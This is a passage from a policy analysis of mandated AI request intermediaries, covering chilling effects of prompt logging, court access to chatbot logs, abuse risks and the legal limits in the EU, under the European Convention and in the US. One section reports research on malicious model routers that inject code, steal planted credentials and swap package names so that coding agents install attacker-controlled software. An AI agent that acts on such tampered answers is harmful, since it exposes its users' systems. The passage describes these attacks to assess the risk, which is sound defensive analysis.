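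The hardest choice for lawmakers would be over encryption. If they copied CALEA's encryption exemption, a user and a model provider could encrypt their exchange so that the intermediary couldn't read it, and the people the police most wanted to watch would have a reason to do so. Without the exemption, every user would have to let the intermediary read their requests, and anyone running a model on their own computer would still avoid monitoring.

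## Does logging prompts change what people ask?

If users know that an intermediary can read and store their requests, some may stop asking certain questions. Researchers call this a chilling effect when people give up lawful behaviour because they fear being watched or punished. The term covers a nurse who stops asking about sedatives because of the log, but not a would-be poisoner, whom the log is meant to deter.

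### Why the effect is hard to measure

Questions that people decide not to ask leave no record, so to measure a chilling effect, researchers have to estimate what people would have done without the surveillance. *Chilling Effects* (Penney, 2016) describes decades of doubt that anyone could do this. Researchers could instead ask people directly, but Daniel Solove, a privacy scholar whom Penney quotes, objected that if researchers accept such statements at face value, anyone can establish a chilling effect by claiming one. In 2013 the US Supreme Court dismissed fears of this kind as "too speculative".

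People also report more caution than they seem to practise. In a 2020 survey of 1,202 Swiss internet users, between 20% and 45% said they held back from various online activities because they felt watched. Studies of actual behaviour usually find smaller changes.

### Searches after the Snowden revelations

In June 2013 newspapers began publishing documents from Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA). The documents revealed PRISM, a programme through which the agency obtained data from American internet companies. Because the news broke suddenly, researchers could compare behaviour before and after it.

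Penney chose 48 English Wikipedia articles that matched the terrorism keywords the Department of Homeland Security used to monitor social media, such as "dirty bomb" and "suicide attack". People viewed them 81 million times between January 2012 and August 2014. Average monthly views fell by 19.5% after the June 2013 revelations, from about 2.8 million to 2.2 million. Penney fitted separate trend lines to the months before and after the revelations to tell a sudden drop from a gradual one.

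The article on Hamas distorted the totals because it had 1.2 million views in July 2014, during the Gaza war, compared with about 72,000 in an ordinary month. Without that article, views immediately dropped by just under 25% and went from rising by about 41,000 a month to falling by about 26,000 a month.

English Wikipedia as a whole also lost 15% of its views that June, so surveillance could account for about 10 points of the drop. Penney also compared the 30 articles that independent raters had found most sensitive with articles about domestic security agencies, which people should not worry about reading.

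| Articles | Immediate fall, first model | Immediate fall, corrected model |
|---|---|---|
| 30 most sensitive terrorism articles | 26% | 25% |
| Domestic security articles | 19% | 7% |

The corrected model accounts for one month's views tending to resemble the previous month's. Both versions point to a chilling effect, but the gap between the two groups is 7 points in one and 18 in the other, so its size is very uncertain. Penney also relied on the first fall being statistically significant and the second not, but that does not show that the two falls differ. The Boston Marathon bombing of April 2013 may have raised interest in terrorism just before the revelations and made the later fall look larger.

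Penney asked 415 online raters how likely they would be to avoid each topic if they knew the government was monitoring them. Their average answer was 2.62 on a scale from 1 to 5, slightly below the midpoint.

Marthews and Tucker's *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior* (2014) used Google's published search volumes to compare searches in 11 countries before and after the revelations, covering 282 terms that people had rated for sensitivity. Penney puts the resulting fall in searches for sensitive terms at about 5%. The New Zealand statistics blog StatsChat, in its post *Who's afraid of the NSA?* (2014), called one report that Americans had stopped searching for forbidden words "a wild exaggeration". According to the post, the change was small but definite and appeared only in the United States. A 2017 version of the study covered 41 countries and found significant falls in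 searches both for terms that might interest a government and for personally sensitive ones.

Neither study could track individuals, so some of the missing searches may have moved elsewhere. Other researchers found that traffic to DuckDuckGo, a search engine that promises not to track its users, rose sharply in June 2013. A chatbot user worried about logging could likewise switch to a model running on their own computer or to one of the anonymous resellers.

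### Experiments and null results

Experiments can separate the effects of surveillance from those of other news because researchers randomly choose who is reminded of surveillance. In 2023 Elizabeth Stoycheff showed 540 Americans a website with either a cookie notice, which signals tracking, or a notice about content moderation. Both notices provoked negative feelings, but only the tracking notice led to a chilling effect.

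*Dataveillance inhibits legitimate communication* (Festic, Büchi and colleagues, 2026) reports the most thorough experiment. Over six weeks, 827 Swiss internet users received 19 prompts, each containing a notification and a news article on a sensitive subject. Each time, participants had a 70% chance of getting a version that mentioned data collection. For example, one control article covered American abortion bans, while the version mentioning data collection covered women deleting period-tracking apps because they feared the data would be used against them.

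After the surveillance version, the same people's comfort with sharing an opinion on the subject was 0.17 points lower on a five-point scale. Their odds of searching for information about it fell by 13%, so someone who would otherwise have searched half the time would have done so about 47% of the time. Their odds of answering a personal question fell by 23%. The finding on searches is the most persuasive, because participants had to paste in a link to something they had found.

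These effects are small, but the surveillance articles also only slightly raised people's sense of being watched, from 3.69 to 3.77 out of 5. Most participants apparently felt watched already. Some of the articles may also have suggested the response, as the one about deleting apps did. People who received more surveillance articles overall were slightly less willing to search, but no less willing to give opinions or personal details. This is weak evidence against a lasting effect, because nearly everyone received a similar number of these articles by chance.

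Other studies that Festic and colleagues review found little or no effect. Teaching 500 Austrian students about data collection did not change their behaviour. A German law against online hate speech had no clear effect on the number or tone of comments on ten Facebook pages, although page owners deleted slightly more of them. In Hong Kong, a survey of 504 people before and after the national security law found no direct chilling effect on political expression. Opponents of the government feared the law more, but they responded by guarding their privacy and became more politically active. The most frightened people may also have been the least willing to answer the survey.

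Together, the studies support a modest average effect that varies with the subject and the person. In the Swiss experiment, the estimated effect on opinions ranged from a 0.5-point fall for some participants to a slight rise for others. Women, older people and those with less education were less comfortable overall, though the surveillance articles did not clearly affect them more.

### What people withhold from chatbots

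Research on AI chatbots has mostly found that people disclose a great deal despite their privacy worries. In a survey reported in *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025), 47% of respondents used ChatGPT for health advice, 27% for mental health support and 13% for legal guidance, although many had expressed reservations about chatbot privacy. Spread Privacy's *Survey*, from the company behind DuckDuckGo, found that a third of chatbot users tell chatbots things they keep from other people. The company has a commercial interest in privacy, but interview studies have found similar results.

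The pattern also holds for sexual subjects. *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026) studied women who asked chatbots about sexual and reproductive health. They often thought chatbots were riskier than search engines or period-tracking apps, and some feared prosecution. They still typed in extensive personal details, largely to get answers that fitted their own case. In *Privacy in Human-AI Romantic Relationships* (2026), 13 participants described telling AI partners about things like sexual experiences, traumatic memories and medical conditions, while four were more reserved.

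Much of this openness seems to depend on people not thinking about the record of their chats. *Disclose with Care* (2026) had 188 people discuss a sensitive topic with an interviewing chatbot and found they tended to overshare. Those who could revise their transcripts afterwards with an AI's help left fewer personal details in them. *Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns* (2025) interviewed 21 people who used general-purpose chatbots for mental health. One said she would "definitely" expect chatbots to follow the same laws that protect her health information, which they generally don't. According to IAPP's *New study maps the privacy gap in consumer AI*, Gemini is the only one of the five services studied that prominently warns users not to enter anything they wouldn't want a reviewer to see.

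People may behave differently when they are constantly aware of being logged. *I, Robot?* (2025) is the diary of a person who uses a device to speak and recorded their own conversations to train a personalised AI version of it. Within two weeks, they were avoiding certain words and phrases. This is one person's experience, and the log covered everyday speech rather than chatbot prompts, but few studies come closer to constant and conspicuous recording. The effect depends on what people believe about a log, which can differ from what it contains. In *The Impact of a Chatbot's Ephemerality-Framing on Self-Disclosure Perceptions* (2025), researchers told some participants that the chatbot would not keep their conversations, but logged every message for debugging and word counts.

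Christakis (2026), in *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*, argues that uncertainty about confidentiality already makes users censor themselves. That is plausible, but studies of chatbot users mostly describe what people disclosed and how they felt about it. Researchers could test the claim directly by telling randomly chosen users that a reviewer or the police might read their prompts, then counting the health, legal and sexual questions they asked over the following weeks.

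### How courts and police obtain prompts

Users have good reason to worry about these records. The largest disclosures so far have come from *The New York Times* v. OpenAI, a copyright lawsuit that the court has combined with 15 others. In 2025 the court ordered OpenAI to preserve chats it would otherwise have deleted, an order that *Position* (2025) describes as affecting hundreds of millions of users.

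The newspapers then asked for a sample, to look for chats that reproduced their articles. On 7 November 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. She rejected OpenAI's offer to search for the relevant conversations and produce only those (ABA Journal, *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*). In December she found that OpenAI had not shown how users' privacy would be at risk, given the removal of identifying details and a court order protecting the data (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs*, 2025). A district judge upheld her orders on 5 January 2026, and OpenAI says in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* that it has complied.

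In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over another 88 million logs, bringing the total to 108 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). Nearly all came from people with no connection to the lawsuit. Removing names helps, but people often identify themselves in what they type.

Ordinary litigants can also obtain chats. *They confided in ChatGPT. Their secrets ended up in court*, by Waldvogel and De Vynck, describes a plaintiff known as R.K.C., who sued four social media companies for harming his mental health. The companies' lawyers put his intimate conversations with ChatGPT into the public record, including a question about what his father meant by a remark. By late July 2026, he had settled with three of the companies and dropped his case against the fourth.

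Prosecutors have used chats as well. ChatGPT conversations are central to the arson case over the fire that officials say later reignited as the 2025 Palisades fire in Los Angeles, according to DT Next's *Chatbot confessions*. The defendant has pleaded not guilty. A federal judge in New York ruled in 2026 that the former head of a bankrupt financial company could not shield his AI chats from prosecutors. beSpacific's *Major law firms are warning clients* (2026) reports that American lawyers now tell clients not to treat chatbots as confidants. Lawyers are creating this chilling effect deliberately and for sound reasons, but it may do the most harm to people who ask a chatbot about the law because they can't afford a lawyer.

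Police may soon be able to look for suspects by searching what people have asked chatbots. Part 2 of *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*, also by Christakis, discusses the "reverse-prompt warrant", which police would use to make a company identify everyone who had entered a particular prompt. If the prompt were about a fatal dose of a sedative, the company would have to identify nurses and novelists as well as any murderer. An intermediary that stored prompts for several providers could answer such a warrant for all of them at once.

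Companies also report users without a warrant. *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* (Cheon, Joo and colleagues, 2026) describes two cases. In September 2026 police in Florida arrested a woman who had told Claude she would attack the sheriff's office with a gun. Anthropic had detected the messages and contacted the authorities. In June 2025 OpenAI suspended an account over conversations about gun violence but did not tell the police, and the following February the account's owner killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. Victims' families and others have good reason to want companies to report more. *OpenAI ordered to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California lawsuits* (The News International, 2026) reports that a judge has since refused to keep the killer's chats confidential.

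Users can't easily work out what would trigger a report. Cheon and colleagues read 27 public documents from six American AI companies and found that none of the companies disclosed which specific facts lead it to contact the police, or whether it tells the user afterwards. Christakis adds that the number of reports and the share made in error are almost entirely hidden from the public. This uncertainty probably deters some people whom no company would report, such as those who want to talk about violent thoughts they don't intend to act on.

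### Would an intermediary's log add to the chill?

*Strategic Analysis of Dissent and Self-Censorship* (2025) presents a mathematical model in which people decide how openly to dissent based on how closely an authority watches them, how much dissent it tolerates and how severely it punishes the rest. Providers generally store prompts for a time, and most people in the Swiss experiment already felt watched, so a second copy of a prompt barely changes how closely a user is watched. It could still deter users, however, because a new recipient could change what happens to them afterwards.

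The events of 2013 suggest that who receives the records matters most. Google held its users' searches both before and after June 2013, but the revelations changed what the public knew about the government's access to them. An intermediary that released records only under a warrant would therefore probably chill users little more than the provider does. One that reported suspicious prompts to the authorities without being asked would probably chill them more, particularly on subjects such as abortion, immigration and drugs, where people may fear the authorities themselves.

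Several participants in *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026), a study of people who use chatbots for emotional support, had chosen Claude over ChatGPT because of its stated privacy protections at the time. If every provider had to send its traffic through a logging intermediary, that choice would no longer protect them.

Publicity about a mandate could affect what people ask as much as the logging itself. Lawmakers would debate the mandate openly, and many people would learn from the debate that providers were already keeping their prompts. Part of any chill would then be a reaction to that existing practice. It would be unfair to blame the mandate for that part, though people would still be holding back questions.

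Even a small chilling effect could stop more harmless questions than a filter does. Suppose one request in 20 concerns something sensitive, and logging reduces those requests by 5%, the fall that Marthews and Tucker found in searches. That would remove 0.25% of all requests, five times the 0.05% that Anthropic's newer classifiers wrongly refuse. The comparison is rough, because people may not treat prompts as they treated searches in 2013, and the share of sensitive requests is a guess. Unlike wrongly blocked requests, questions that people decide not to type leave nothing for an operator to review.

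### Metadata or text?

A metadata log should deter people less than a content log, because it doesn't record what they asked. According to Stanford CIS, American law also generally protects the contents of a communication more strongly than records of who contacted whom, and courts have counted search queries and information typed into website forms as contents.

The evidence for a smaller chilling effect is indirect. An experiment on digital advertising in the United States and the Netherlands found that people's reactions depended on how companies collected their data. The 2013 studies can't separate the effects of the two kinds of log, because newspapers revealed the NSA's bulk collection of phone metadata in the same week as PRISM.

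Metadata can also be sensitive. A record that someone used a general chatbot reveals almost nothing, but a record that they used an abortion advice service, or an AI companion at 2 a.m., may reveal something they want to hide. An intermediary that required the pharmacy to identify its customers would hold far more sensitive metadata, even if it never stored their questions.

If a metadata log shows which account used which provider, the police can also take a warrant to that provider and ask for the text of the conversations. The privacy risk of a metadata log therefore depends on what the provider keeps. A hospital whose provider stores no prompts would lose little privacy under a metadata rule.

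## How could an intermediary be abused, and which legal limits apply?

A government could extend the filter of an intermediary that reads, records or blocks AI requests to new subjects, or use it against critics. Employees could exploit the records, and hackers could break in. Each of these abuses has already happened with a similar system.

### A filter finds new uses

BT, Britain's largest internet access provider, built a system called Cleanfeed to block images of child sexual abuse. In 2011 six film studios asked the High Court to make BT use it against Newzbin2, a members-only site that helped people find pirated films. The studios had already won a judgment against an earlier version of the site, but its operators had moved abroad, as the European Audiovisual Observatory recounts.

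BT had trouble resisting the order because its blocking system, Cleanfeed, already existed. According to a summary of the case, *Twentieth Century Fox Film Corp and Others v British Telecommunications Plc*, the judge held that BT had proclaimed its ability to prevent other abuse of its network and could not now deny it. The final order, quoted in SCL's *Newzbin Block*, named Cleanfeed and gave BT 14 days to comply. It was the first such order against an access provider under British copyright law, according to Out-Law's *High Court forces BT to block links to pirate site*. Orders to block The Pirate Bay followed in 2012, and in 2014 the same judge extended the remedy to sites selling counterfeit luxury goods.

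Function creep, the spread of a control from its first purpose to others, can happen without bad faith. A judge approved each of these steps, and the targets were breaking the law. Once a filter exists, nobody can object that filtering is impossible, and new targets are easy to add. If an intermediary could stop requests about nerve agents, a record company could reasonably ask why it didn't also stop requests for song lyrics. A clear statute can slow the process. CALEA, for example, still doesn't cover messaging apps more than 30 years after Congress passed it.

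### Secret lists and political targets

In 2009 WikiLeaks published what it said was the Australian communications regulator's secret list of banned web pages. The Taipei Times (2009) reported that the list included a dental office's website. The government denied that the leaked list was the regulator's, but a manager at the office said the regulator had confirmed that her site was on its list. At the time, the list went only to makers of filters that families could choose to install, but the government was proposing a compulsory nationwide filter. It dropped the plan in 2012.

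According to the OpenNet Initiative, the regulator had also put some of WikiLeaks' own pages on the list because they linked to sites on Denmark's blocklist. The regulator may have been applying its rules mechanically, but its secret list still covered pages that let the public examine another secret list. The regulator later said that its list contained no WikiLeaks pages.

Russia extended its website-blocking system to political speech. A 2012 law initially covered child abuse images and material about drugs and suicide. From February 2014 the Prosecutor General could also order blocks, without going to court, on sites that called for unauthorised protests. The next month the authorities blocked three news and opinion sites critical of the government, including one run by the opposition politician Garry Kasparov. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2020 that the blocks had violated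 freedom of expression. The prosecutors had blocked whole sites without identifying the pages that broke the law.

Political misuse of an AI filter could be harder to expose than either of these, because a classifier has no list to inspect, only parameters that produce a score. Anyone who obtained the Australian list could check whether a dentist was on it. To test a classifier, outsiders would have to send it thousands of questions and look for a pattern, as Ablove and colleagues did with Chinese chatbots.

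### Misuse by the people in charge

An intermediary's staff can misuse records they already have access to. In 2022 an American jury convicted Ahmad Abouammo, a former Twitter manager, of acting as an agent of Saudi Arabia. He had taken money and a luxury watch in return for looking up the private details of accounts that criticised the Saudi royal family. Prosecutors say a second employee, who fled to Saudi Arabia, looked up more than 6,000 accounts.

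Companies also misuse records for profit. In 2024 the FCC fined the largest American mobile carriers nearly $200 million for selling access to customers' locations without proper consent, and the carriers challenged the fines in court. They already had this metadata because a phone network has to track each phone's location.

An AI gateway can also change what passes through it. Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026) tested 428 model routers in *Your Agent Is Mine*. They bought access to 28, some from sellers on Chinese shopping sites, and found the other 400 free in public communities. Nine of the 428 inserted malicious code into answers. Seventeen touched Amazon cloud credentials that the researchers had planted as bait, and one stole cryptocurrency using a private key belonging to the researchers.

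Altered answers are most dangerous when the customer is an AI agent, a program that acts on a model's answers without waiting for a person. If a model's answer includes a software package for a programmer's agent to install, a dishonest router can substitute the name of a package that the attacker controls, and the agent will install it. The researchers also set up poorly secured decoys, which exposed 99 credentials across 440 sessions of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In 401 of those sessions, the agent was already running without asking for approval.

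The routers in this study were cheap or free services with little to lose, so their 2% rate of code injection is weak evidence of how a licensed company would behave. The 2% figure may also be an underestimate, because two routers attacked only under certain conditions, and others could have done the same undetected. Resellers can also change a model's behaviour in less obvious ways. Zhang and colleagues found that harmfulness scores for answers from unofficial resellers were sometimes nearly twice those from the official service, and sometimes lower.

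### Attacks on LiteLLM in 2026

LiteLLM is an open-source gateway that many companies run to reach several model providers. Attackers hit it repeatedly in 2026, and the two largest attacks spread malicious code through the project's own releases.

On 24 March hackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM that stole passwords, cloud keys and other secrets from computers. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) traced the attack to Trivy, a security scanner the project used on its own code. The update said the files were available for about 40 minutes, but advised anyone who had installed LiteLLM during a period of more than five hours to check their systems. According to TechInformed, the AI hiring company Mercor confirmed a security incident tied to the releases. eSecurity Planet's *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* includes an estimate that the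 attack may have exposed more than 2,500 organisations.

The second attack began with a mistake in May, when someone at LiteLLM put a configuration file containing a master key in a public repository. Jensen and Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, LiteLLM's own account, describe what followed:

1. Staff quickly removed the file and noted that the key needed to be revoked, but nobody revoked it.
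2. On 10 October an attacker used the key to enter an internal tool, and found a token there that gave full control of LiteLLM's code repositories.
3. The attacker used that access to steal more tokens, including those of two engineers, and looked mainly for keys to model providers' services.
4. Releases normally needed approval from an account tied to a physical device in the office. LiteLLM had relaxed that rule the same week so that any two engineers could approve one. The attacker used one stolen identity to request a release and another to approve it.
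5. On 21 October the malicious version went out. Staff stopped the main downloads after about an hour and three quarters.

The security company Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads (Martin, 2026, *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*). Within four and a half hours of the release, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon logins to see which AI models the logins could reach. By 26 October, no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach, and a download doesn't always mean somebody ran the software.

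Between these two attacks, hackers exploited flaws in the gateway itself. They attacked one within about 36 hours of its disclosure, searching for the database tables that hold customers' access keys, according to ThaiCERT's *SQL Injection Vulnerability Found in LiteLLM* (2026). Help Net Security's *LiteLLM vulnerability under active attack, CISA warns (CVE-2026-42271)* describes attacks on another. In March, LiteLLM also disclosed that logs from some customers' own content filters could include, in readable form, the access keys sent with each request.

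The reported thefts were mostly of credentials, and published accounts do not describe anyone copying stored prompts. An attacker with a company's gateway keys could probably read its prompts, but there is less evidence for that step. The Salt Typhoon breach of American telephone companies is the better example of intruders taking communications records in bulk.

### One company with everyone's requests

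LiteLLM's customers run their own copies of the software, which limited the damage. Companies that hadn't installed the new version, or that used the separate enterprise release in October, were unaffected. A single mandated intermediary would run one system for everybody, so an intruder who got in once could read the pharmacy's questions, a law firm's draft contracts and the research plans of two rival drug companies. An employee of the intermediary could read the same material, which would be valuable to a competitor.

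A single intermediary could also stop all of its customers at once by accident. In February 2026 a LiteLLM fault rejected all requests to newly added Anthropic models for about three hours, but only for customers whose access rules took a certain form. In September another fault caused dozens of crashes at one customer. Cloudflare runs a larger network, and on 18 November 2025 an oversized file in its bot-detection system crashed the software that carries its customers' traffic. The services that failed included ChatGPT and X. A three-hour failure at an intermediary handling a billion requests a day would stop about 125 million of them.

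An intentional shutdown is a bigger worry. Today a pharmacy that loses its account with one reseller can open one with another. If the law required every request to go through one company, an order to that company could remove a newspaper, a charity or a model provider from the market, and the target could not switch to a competitor while it appealed.

### What would courts allow?

Most of the legal limits come from EU law, the European Convention on Human Rights, and the US Constitution. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) interprets EU law, including the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. The European Court of Human Rights, a separate court, applies the Convention in 46 countries, including Britain and Turkey. In the United States, the main limits come from the First Amendment, on speech, and the Fourth, on searches.

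None of these courts has ruled on a mandated inference intermediary. The table gives the likely outcome for duties that cover every user, based on rulings about similar systems.

| Duty | EU law | European Convention | US Constitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content filtering | Probably barred if national law imposes it; a narrow EU law is uncertain | Allowed with a precise law, limited targets and court review | Probably barred if the forbidden subjects are broad; uncertain if they are narrow |
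| Content logs | Very probably barred | Barred if security services have open access; otherwise uncertain | Disputed; police would probably need a warrant to read them |
| Metadata logs | Mostly barred for ordinary crime, but under review | Allowed only with strong safeguards | Probably allowed |
| Customer checks | Probably allowed | Probably allowed | Probably allowed for businesses; harder for every user |

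### Filtering everyone's requests

The leading European judgment is the CJEU's *Scarlet v SABAM* (2011). SABAM, a Belgian society that manages authors' copyrights, had asked a court to make the access provider Scarlet install a filter against illegal file-sharing. The filter would have checked all customers' communications as a preventive measure, at Scarlet's expense and for an unlimited time. The CJEU ruled out the order because EU legislation forbade member states to impose general monitoring duties on such companies. It also found that the filter would not strike a fair balance between copyright and the provider's freedom to run a business, its customers' data protection and their freedom to receive information.

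A few months later the court applied the same reasoning to Netlog, a social network that would have had to monitor almost all the data of all its users, as the European Audiovisual Observatory explains. Article 8 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's 2022 law on online services, keeps the ban on general monitoring.

Lawyers writing on Mondaq thought *Scarlet* would have little practical effect, because claimants rarely asked for anything so sweeping. A mandated AI filter would be that sweeping, since it would check every prompt from every customer, permanently and before any wrongdoing. The only open question would be who paid for it.

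Such a mandate could still survive for two reasons. First, Article 8 protects companies that transmit or store other people's information, and lawyers disagree about whether it covers AI. The case for protection is stronger for a gateway that passes on the pharmacy's prompts, because it resembles an access provider, than for a model provider that generates the answers itself. Second, Article 8 binds national authorities, but the EU's legislators could write an exception into a new law. That law would then have to comply only with the Charter, under which the CJEU has sometimes accepted filters. In 2022 the court upheld a copyright law that in practice makes large platforms filter uploads, on condition that the filters can tell lawful uploads from unlawful ones. A filter can meet that condition more easily for a copy of a known song than for the sedative question.

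The European Court of Human Rights has focused on collateral damage from website blocking. In *Yıldırım v. Turkey* (2012), a Turkish court sought to block one website accused of insulting the memory of Atatürk, the founder of modern Turkey. The authorities blocked all of Google Sites, the service that hosted it, and a doctoral student lost access to his own academic site. In *Kharitonov v. Russia* (2020), a publisher's site became unreachable because it shared an IP address with a blocked site of cannabis-themed stories.

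The court found violations of freedom of expression in both cases. Under these judgments a country may block material, but it needs a precise law, a way to challenge the block in court, and some assessment of what else the block will affect. An AI filter that told users when it had blocked them and let them appeal might meet these requirements, though most people would not appeal over one blocked question. The judgments also have limited force. Turkey blocked all of Wikipedia from 2017 to 2020, years after losing the *Yıldırım* case.

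American courts are most hostile to prior restraint, a government measure that stops speech before anyone has heard it. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), the Supreme Court ruled against a Rhode Island commission that sent distributors lists of books it considered unfit for young people. The commission couldn't ban a book, but distributors stopped selling the listed ones to avoid trouble. An AI intermediary acting on a government list of forbidden subjects would be in much the same position as those distributors. The judge in the Pennsylvania web-blocking case also treated that state's law as a prior restraint.

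The law is less clear for very dangerous information. In 1979 a federal judge temporarily stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere, so no higher court settled the question. A filter limited to nerve agents and engineered viruses would have a better chance in court than one covering "harmful" content in general.

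A court would first have to decide whether a chatbot's answer is speech. In May 2025, in a Florida lawsuit over a 14-year-old's suicide, Judge Anne Conway said she was not prepared to hold at that stage that the output of Character.AI's chatbots was speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before any appeals court had reviewed the issue. Those who think the answers are protected note that people have a First Amendment right to receive information, whatever produced it, and Conway allowed Character.AI to assert its users' rights. Critics reply that a machine has no message to express. The pharmacy customer's question is her own speech either way, so a filter that blocked prompts would be harder to defend than one that blocked only answers.

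The Fourth Amendment is a separate obstacle if the intermediary reports what it finds. The amendment normally restricts only the government, but a private company can count as the government's agent when it conducts searches because the government requires them. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court applied the amendment to drug tests that railways carried out under federal rules, but upheld the tests as a reasonable safety measure.

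Congress has avoided this problem with child abuse images. Federal law requires online companies to report the images they discover, but states that they have no duty to search for them. Courts have therefore generally accepted the evidence as the result of voluntary scanning. A law that made an intermediary scan every prompt and report suspects would give defendants an argument for excluding the evidence. Supporters could cite *Skinner* to argue that public safety justifies the searches. That argument is weaker for searching private conversations than for testing train drivers, who work in a heavily regulated industry.

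### Storing the text

A general duty to store prompts and answers would probably be unlawful in the EU. In a 2015 judgment about data transfers to the United States, the CJEU said that a law giving public authorities generalised access to the content of communications compromises the essence of the right to private life. This is the strongest objection in EU law, because no public benefit can justify compromising the essence of a right.

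In *Podchasov v. Russia* (2024), the European Court of Human Rights found that a law close to a content-logging mandate violated the right to private life. The law required messaging services such as Telegram to keep the text of all users' messages for six months and to help the security services decrypt them. The court objected partly to the security services' direct access to the data, so a mandate that released prompts only under a warrant would be easier to defend, though storing every user's text would remain the main difficulty.

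In the United States, the dispute is more about access than storage. Under the third-party doctrine, people generally lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they hand to a company. The Supreme Court applied it to bank records in 1976 and to dialed phone numbers in 1979. If the doctrine covered prompts, the police could read the intermediary's content log without a warrant, unless a statute prohibited it.

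Most of the reasoning since then points the other way. In 2010 a federal appeals court held in *United States v. Warshak* that the police need a warrant to read emails held by a provider. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court required a warrant for a week or more of phone location records. A conversation with a chatbot is closer to an email than to a dialled number, although the chatbot company receives the conversation as well as carrying it. The legal scholar Orin Kerr has argued that even making a provider preserve a customer's messages for the police is a seizure. If courts agreed, a law that made an intermediary store everyone's prompts would need a justification even before any officer read one.

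### Storing metadata

In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), the CJEU struck down an EU directive that made telephone and internet companies keep metadata on everyone's communications for six months to two years. The metadata did not include the content of the communications, but the court reasoned that, taken together, it could reveal people's habits, movements and social contacts. In 2016 the court applied the same principle to national laws.

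The court allowed exceptions in October 2020. Governments may require general retention for a limited time when they face a serious threat to national security (Wery, 2021, *Conservation des données de trafic, de connexion et de localisation*). They may also require companies, in order to fight serious crime, to keep the network addresses from which people connect. In the same judgments, the court ruled against making companies hand over everyone's traffic data in bulk (Wery, 2020, *Terrorisme et vie privée sont-ils inconciliables ?*). It also extended the limits on retention to hosting companies through the EU's general data protection law, so a government could not avoid those limits simply by arguing that an AI gateway is not a telephone company.

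In April 2024 the court went further and allowed France to make companies keep network addresses for use against online copyright infringement, provided they stored them separately from other data. The court could allow much more if it follows an opinion on a Belgian retention law, given on 3 September 2026 by Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the CJEU. The CJEU's press release, *Retention of electronic communications data* (2026), summarises the opinion, which proposes that the court reject several of Belgium's rules, partly because they let companies decide which data to keep and for how long. But the opinion also argues that general retention of traffic and location data could be lawful if technical barriers kept the categories of data apart, so that nobody could combine them into a picture of a person's life.

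Berthélémy and Lund (2026), in *Advocate General rolls out the red carpet for Commission's mass data retention plans*, object that this would open the way to mass retention. They write for the digital rights groups EDRi and IT-Pol Denmark, and EDRi's Belgian member is among those challenging the law. Belgium had to replace two earlier laws after the 2014 and 2020 rulings. The current law limits some retention to particular areas, but Berthélémy and Lund say the criteria cover almost the whole country. The Advocate General's opinion does not bind the court.

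Even the Advocate General's approach would suit an AI metadata log badly, because investigators want to know which account called which model and when, and the barriers are meant to prevent anyone from linking those details. A gateway could still keep the records it needs for billing, since companies already have a lawful reason to hold them for a limited period. The AI Act's logging rules avoid much of the problem because they cover the operation of listed high-risk systems, not everyone's communications.

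An American metadata mandate would face fewer obstacles. In *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974), the Supreme Court upheld a law that requires banks to keep copies of customers' cheques and other records, and the 1979 ruling on dialled numbers covers metadata of this kind. Opponents would rely on *Carpenter*, which protected location records because they showed so much about a person's life. Their argument would be stronger against a log that named individual users than against one that recorded only the pharmacy's account.

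### Checking customers

Identity checks have the firmest legal basis of the four duties. In *Breyer v. Germany* (2020), the European Court of Human Rights accepted a law that made people identify themselves to buy a prepaid SIM card, because the data were limited and did not include communications. In its 2020 judgments, the CJEU also let countries require companies to keep basic identity data. In the United States, banks have long had similar duties.

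Police access to an intermediary's records could still cause problems. Los Angeles once required hotels to show their guest registers to any officer who asked. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down that rule because it gave hotels no chance to contest a demand before a neutral decision-maker. The hotels had not challenged the duty to keep the registers. An AI law could similarly require the intermediary to record which company holds an account, but make the police go through a court to see that record.

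Checks on every end user would be more open to challenge, because American law protects anonymous speech. Supporters of identity checks can cite *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), in which the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring pornography sites to verify visitors' ages. But the majority relied on the state's power to keep sexual material from children, who have no right to see it. That reasoning would not easily cover an adult or a teenager asking a chatbot about ibuprofen without giving a name.

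## Which designs would reduce the harms, and what would each give up?

An intermediary is most dangerous when one company reads and stores everyone's requests. Lawmakers could keep some of an intermediary's uses without giving one company that access. The five designs below differ mainly in who holds the text of the requests.

| Design | What it can enforce | What it exposes | Whom users must trust |
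|---|---|---|---|
| Duties on the model provider, with outside audit | Filters and records at providers the law can reach | Nothing new, apart from the samples auditors read | The provider and its auditor |
| Customer checks and metadata logs only | Tracing an account and cutting it off | Who used which model, when and how much | Whoever holds the identities |
| Content logs kept by the deployer, opened by court order | Investigation of a known incident | One deployer's conversations at a time | The deployer, not to alter or delete them |
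| Filter for a few grave categories | Blocking some requests as they happen | Every request, while the filter reads it | The operator, and whoever can lengthen the list |
| Checking agent that answers to the user | Protection of the user from bad answers | Conversations, to software the user chose | The maker of the agent |

Regulators could put duties on the model provider and have an outside auditor check compliance, which would add no company between the user and the model. But audits usually come after the harm, and a foreign provider with no assets in the country can ignore the law.

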